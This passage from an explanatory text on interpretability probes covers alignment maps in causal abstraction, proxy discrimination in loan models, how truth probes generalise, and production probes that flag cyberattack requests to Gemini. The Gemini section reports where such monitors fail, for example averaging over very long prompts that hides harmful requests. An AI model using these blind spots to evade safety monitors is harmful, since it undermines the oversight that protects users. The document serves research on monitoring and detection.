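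Finding the corresponding part requires an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations so that the variable has its own coordinates. The researcher applies the map to both activation vectors, swaps those coordinates, applies the inverse map and runs the rest of the network. Researchers usually train the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Most use a rotation, which is linear, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

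Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this restriction, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every output can be reached from some set of activations. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough units in the right order for the algorithm's variables.

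An unrestricted map can then act as a lookup table, giving each input's activations whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. A swap typically produces a combination of coordinates that no real input has, and the map can send that combination to any activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Every swap then passes, whether or not the network computes anything like the variable.

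The theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's variable records which of the two names is repeated, and the network should answer with the other. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a nonlinear map with eight layers matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training started, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm to two smaller models that never learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the large model was fully trained.

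In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but nonlinear maps showed no such difference. The linear result alone might suggest where the network stores the comparisons. For an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, all the maps stayed at about 50%, apparently because the nonlinear map was too small.

These results mean that the choice of observer complexity still matters in causal work. Just as a powerful observer can learn a property from its labels, a powerful alignment map can learn from the desired outputs how to control the network. A successful swap may therefore depend more on what the map has learned than on what the network computes. Many of the same remedies apply, such as comparing with an untrained copy, using control tasks, and plotting success against the map's complexity. In Sutter and colleagues'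 experiments, the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, which testing at a single level of complexity would not have shown.

The objection is weaker when the observer used for the intervention was trained only on labels. Li and colleagues trained their nonlinear observer for Othello without data on how the network's moves changed after an edit, so those changes were a real test. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on this kind of result.

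Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between allowing only linear maps, which risks missing nonlinear codes, and allowing any map, which lets a researcher find codes everywhere. A researcher can sometimes avoid both problems by proposing a specific code that could turn out to be wrong. Csordás and colleagues did this when they tested for storage by magnitude, because their test allowed only one form of nonlinear code.

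### Does a loan model discriminate by proxy?

A model may not use the information that an observer can read from its activations. Yet if an observer can predict applicants' race or gender from a loan model's activations, Allen wants the lender to conclude that the model discriminates by proxy, and then to remove the proxies or modify the model. Suppose the applications show years of part-time work, from which an observer can guess an applicant's sex 90% of the time. The model might carry the number of years through its layers but base its decisions only on income and debts. An observer of the raw applications, or of an untrained copy of the model, might guess applicants' sex just as well.

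A low score also wouldn't show that the model refuses women and men at similar rates. Suppose half of all applicants are women, 30% of women and 10% of men have a certain gap in their employment history, and the model refuses everyone with such a gap. It then refuses women three times as often as men. If the activations carry no other clue to sex, the best observer predicts "woman" for applicants with the gap and "man" for the rest. It is right for 30% of women and 90% of men, or 60% overall, which is only ten points better than guessing at random.

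A complete absence of information would tell us more. The model's decisions depend on the application only through the model's activations, so if a layer that every decision passes through contained no information about sex, the model would approve men and women at the same rate. However, an observer's failure to read sex from a layer can't prove that the information is absent, and as the example shows, even a weak trace can matter.

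The lender could test whether the model uses a proxy by swapping the sex-related part of the activations between applicants and seeing which decisions change. The swap may also change other properties, a problem that Canby and colleagues measured. If men in the data earn more on average, a direction that predicts sex probably also carries information about income, so decisions could change because of income instead. Changing one field of an application at a time would be easier to interpret, but it can miss proxies made up of several fields.

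The lender also has the original records, so it can compare approval rates for men and women without an observer. If the rates differ, interventions can help identify which information causes the difference, but whether the lender may use that information is a legal and moral question. The observer is still useful for what Barez and colleagues call auditing for encoded sensitive information. It can show the lender that the activations reveal an applicant's race or sex, for instance before the lender shares them or uses them to train another model.

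## Which observers keep their accuracy on other data

An observer that predicts applicants' sex from a loan model's activations may work on last year's applications and fail on next year's. If it relies on years of part-time work, and more men start working part-time, it will misclassify many of them. Its measured accuracy therefore holds only for data similar to the data it was tested on. Researchers have studied this closely in observers that predict whether a statement is true, because these are most useful on statements that nobody has labelled.

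### A clue that reverses

Suppose a language model reads statements about which countries cities are in. Unit A outputs 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Unit B outputs 3 if the city is in the country mentioned and −3 if it isn't, whatever the statement claims.

| Statement | True? | A | B | A + 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Paris is in Poland | No | −1 | −3 | −10 |
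| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 3 | 8 |
| Paris is not in Poland | Yes | 1 | −3 | −8 |

If we train an observer only on statements without "not", the difference of means is (2, 6), so the observer computes A + 3B and outputs "true" when the result is above zero. It classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one wrongly. On a test set with 10% negated statements, its accuracy would still be 90%, so we might not notice the problem.

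Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights finds the same direction. Hidden layers wouldn't help either, because nothing in the training data separates truth from association. High selectivity doesn't rule out this failure, because the failure doesn't come from memorising arbitrary labels. But if we train on all four kinds of statement in equal numbers, the averages are (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false, and the observer reads only A, which already encoded truth before we changed the training data.

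### Negated statements

Early observers of truth failed in much this way. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs on statements about several subjects, such as animals and companies, and tested them on a subject left out of training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with LLaMA 30B and then negated some of the test statements. Depending on the layer, the observers were right about 81–83% of scientific facts but only 37–41% of negated ones. For companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

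Roughly half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The observer scored 37%, which is worse than guessing, so it must have detected something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original observers were probably not finding a representation of truth. However, the negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so an observer could do well in training while mostly ignoring them. Levinstein and Herrmann also recorded activations only from the last nine of the model's 60 layers, where other properties can be harder to read. Their observers had three hidden layers, so complexity evidently didn't keep them from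 learning the wrong clue.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They paired datasets with their opposites, such as "is not in" for "is in" and "smaller" for "larger". They then trained linear observers on one dataset or pair and tested them on the others, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

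Including opposites in training improved average accuracy on the other datasets. When the training statements were about cities, most of the gain came on negated statements about Spanish words, which suggests that the observers mainly needed to see the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the other datasets look nothing like number comparisons. In the two larger models, observers trained on both kinds of comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

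Observers transferred better in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones, and finally the same.

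Units A and B can reproduce this sequence if truth becomes stronger relative to association. In the table, affirmative statements separate along (1, 3) and negated ones along (1, −3), which are nearly opposite. If both units were equally strong, the directions would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If A were three times as strong as B, they would be (3, 1) and (3, −1), which point roughly the same way.

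Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their observers were only detecting how likely a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", a language model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, so among negated statements the probable ones tend to be false. An observer trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did well on affirmative translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative, so an observer of truth that works on both must use something besides probability.

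### Eight ways to fit a linear observer

In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight methods of fitting linear observers to Llama-2-13B-chat's activations, using about 1,500 observers trained on 18 datasets, including simple statements, exam questions and product reviews. Each observer's score on a new dataset was its accuracy divided by that of the best observer trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the observers scored above 80%. The best one, a difference of means trained on questions about categories of encyclopaedia entries, scored about 93%.

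These percentages overstate how well the observers transfer, because guessing doesn't score zero. Guessing is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no dataset, which is 50% of the best observer's accuracy if that observer is always right, and 80% if it is right 62.5% of the time. The winner was also chosen by how well it transferred to the other datasets, which a researcher with only one labelled dataset couldn't have measured.

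Most methods transferred about equally well, but linear discriminant analysis (LDA) did clearly worse. LDA corrects the difference of means $\delta$ for how units vary together, using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the two groups. It did better than the difference of means on the dataset it was fitted on and worse on others. A *Geometry of Truth* researcher reported the same finding in a comment on the comparison.

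The six film reviews from earlier show how such a correction can stop working. B tracked the length of the review. Regression subtracted B from A and got all six reviews right, while the difference of means used only A and got four right. Suppose that in six new reviews B rises twice as fast with length. The favourable vectors become (1, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 8), and the unfavourable ones become (0, 0), (2, 4) and (4, 8). Regression now subtracts too much and its score falls to four, while the difference of means still gets four right.

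Logistic regression makes a similar correction, yet it transferred about as well as the difference of means in the 2024 comparison. LDA may have transferred worse because 400 training questions were too few to estimate its correction well.

### Medical questions in four styles

These studies usually changed the subject, the wording and the type of question at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate these changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and paired each once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an internet forum. They then asked four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether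 each answer was correct, and the observers read the models' activations.

Mishra and colleagues trained observers on 400 of the textbook questions. They compared logistic regression with a difference of means at the layer that worked best for textbook questions, and separately with an observer that had one hidden layer of 128 units. The second comparison seems to use the best layer for each style, so logistic regression has different scores in the two. The table gives the average AUC over the four models, where guessing scores 0.5:

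| Style | Logistic | Difference of means | Logistic, second comparison | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.743 |
| Forum | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.723 | 0.738 |

The difference of means loses the least accuracy when the style changes, partly because it has less to begin with. It beats logistic regression only on clinical notes, the hardest style. The hidden layer's lead over logistic regression is also largest there, so the simplest and most complex observers both do better than logistic regression, which is between them in complexity. Only one of the hidden layer's 16 results, across four models and four styles, was clearly outside the range of statistical uncertainty.

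Outside the textbook row, the test questions include rewritten versions of training questions, which inflates these scores for every observer. On entirely new questions, the average drop was 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference of means, and the observer with a hidden layer scored an average of 0.037 higher than logistic regression. The 0.095 depends on choosing the best layer for each style by its test score. When Mishra and colleagues chose one layer using only textbook questions, the drop for logistic regression grew to 0.160.

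The penalty on large weights in logistic regression seems more likely to have been too weak than too strong. The 400 questions gave 800 training examples, and the layers had at least 2,304 units, so by Cover's count a linear observer could have fitted any labels. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty tied the regression too closely to the textbook style, but a larger penalty moves a regression towards the difference of means, as it did for the six reviews.

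An observer's cutoff may stop working on other data even when the observer still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. AUC doesn't detect this failure because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. For Llama 3 8B, the best cutoff on the observer's probability was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for forum posts. With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, accuracy fell from 74% on textbook questions to about 60% on clinical notes.

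Training an observer on a mixture of all four styles raised its AUC on the three new styles by an average of 0.061 but lowered it slightly on textbook questions. An observer trained only on the patient style did as well as the one trained on the mixture, on average across the four styles.

### Other specialties and other exams

Mishra and colleagues tested changes of specialty and of exam with logistic regression only, so their results don't show whether simpler observers transfer better. Training on seven medical specialties and testing on eight others lowered the AUC by only 0.031. Changing the exam lowered it much more. The AUC of an observer trained on MedQA fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general test for language models, and by 0.21, to 0.56, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. An observer trained on MedMCQA reached an AUC of 0.61 on MedQA.

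To find out why, the researchers rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient histories like those in MedQA and left the answers unchanged. The AUC stayed at 0.56, so the form of the questions wasn't the cause. The researchers suggest that MedMCQA's wrong answers are harder to tell from correct ones.

In another test, Claude rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, and the observer's AUC rose to 0.73. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA questions, but just 0.52 on the original MedMCQA questions. The observer may therefore have learned partly from length, or from some other pattern in the rewriting, and lost that clue on the original exam.

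In the exam comparison, Mishra and colleagues trained observers on rewritten answers and tested them on original ones. Their argument that length doesn't affect their comparisons, because they built all the inputs in the same way, therefore doesn't hold for this one. When they trained and tested observers on MedQA's original answers, where word count had almost no predictive value, the average AUC was 0.65 instead of about 0.78. That is still well above chance, so length can't explain everything the observers detect.

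Negation also continued to cause errors. The observer gave a probability of zero to one correct answer that a drug was unlikely to have caused a patient's symptoms. According to Mishra and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues (2024) found a two-dimensional representation of truth that holds up under negation. Units A and B form such a representation, because association is the exclusive-or of truth and negation. An observer needs examples of both affirmative and negated statements to find the direction in that plane that works for both.

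A simple alternative is to prompt the object model for a yes-or-no answer and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On the two larger models, this did about as well as the logistic observer and lost less accuracy when the style changed (0.063, compared with 0.095 for the logistic observer).

### Pooling a million tokens into one verdict

Observers used in products also need to stay accurate on data unlike their training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe observers that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these observers on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts with so much code that they averaged over 900,000 tokens.

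The observer has to turn the activations at every token into a single verdict. Let $x_j$ be the activation vector at token $j$ of $n$ tokens. The simplest method averages a weighted sum over all tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j.$$

An attention observer first passes each $x_j$ through a small nonlinear network, which gives a vector $y_j$, and then learns which tokens should count most:

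$$f_{\text{attention}}=\sum_{h}\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h\cdot y_j}}.$$

Each $h$ is a separate head with its own learned vectors $q_h$ and $v_h$. A third design, MultiMax, takes only the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{max}}=\sum_h\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

On long prompts, an observer that averages its token scores can miss harmful requests, and one that takes the maximum can flag harmless prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a 500-token prompt, the average is 1.2, and the observer flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, and the observer misses the request. Taking the maximum would still catch it. But if each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cutoff, independently of the others, the maximum wrongly flags 0.05%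 of harmless 500-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones.

The researchers therefore tried a compromise that takes the highest attention average from all windows of ten neighbouring tokens. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system that searches for better programs, to design an observer. The table compares these observers with three Gemini models instructed to classify the prompts. "Conversations" have several turns and either become harmful gradually or discuss security without becoming harmful.

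| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, conversations | False alarms, long | False alarms, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Attention in windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
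| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 13.1% |

On long prompts, an observer's accuracy depends more on its pooling rule than on whether it is linear. The simplest observer is among the worst, but adding complexity was not enough to fix this. The attention observer has a nonlinear network and still misses 88% of harmful requests in long prompts. The linear observer with a moving average misses under 2%, but it raises many false alarms. Small design changes can also matter. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

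Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The windowed observer and AlphaEvolve's design did nearly as well without long training prompts. Both did worse on conversations, missing at least a quarter of the harmful ones even though the training data included some conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many but had more false alarms. The false-alarm rates for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 harmless conversations, so a few cases could change how the methods rank on false alarms.

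The observers cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues combined an observer with Flash by sending Flash only the prompts the observer was uncertain about. With 8% of prompts sent on, the combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the error estimates had large uncertainty. The overall error also covers deliberate attempts to evade detection.

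### What transfer implies about storage

Poor transfer is weak evidence about how the object model stores a property. The two linear observers of Gemini used weights trained in the same way, but one missed 99% of the harmful requests in long prompts and the other missed 2%. The information was linearly readable, but averaging had obscured it for the first observer. A cutoff that doesn't suit the new data can have a similar effect, as in the medical study.

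If neither pooling nor the cutoff caused the drop in accuracy, the researcher can train a new observer on the new data. If the new observer also fails, the property may not be linearly readable from the activations on that data. If it succeeds, the first observer may have relied on a correlate of the property, or the network may store the property along different directions for the two kinds of input.

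An observer trained on two datasets can be accurate on both even if the network records truth along a different direction for each. Suppose the network records truth in unit A for statements about cities and in unit B for statements about numbers, and the other unit is zero each time. An observer that computes A + B then works on both datasets. An observer trained only on cities would read only A and do no better than chance on numbers. Success on a dataset the observer wasn't trained on is therefore better evidence of a shared direction than success after training on both.

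Even then, the shared direction may represent something other than the property. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed. Observers that transfer equally well can also point in different directions. Adding the difference of means for cities to the 13-billion model's activations for false translations moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those for true translations. The direction from logistic regression moved them only 13% of the way, although the two observers classified translations about equally well. In the 70-billion model, the figures were 58% and 55%.

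*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a network might develop a shared direction for truth. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. A network that can tell which kind of text it is reading can therefore predict the rest better. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

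A direction that works across many datasets can still change its meaning within a single text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-playing conversations to a Gemma model and tracked a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. The direction kept working for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, so an observer would have labelled the factual answers as false. Perhaps the direction partly represents what fits the conversation so far, which would agree with Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation. Tests on isolated statements couldn't have revealed the reversal, because they contain no earlier conversation.
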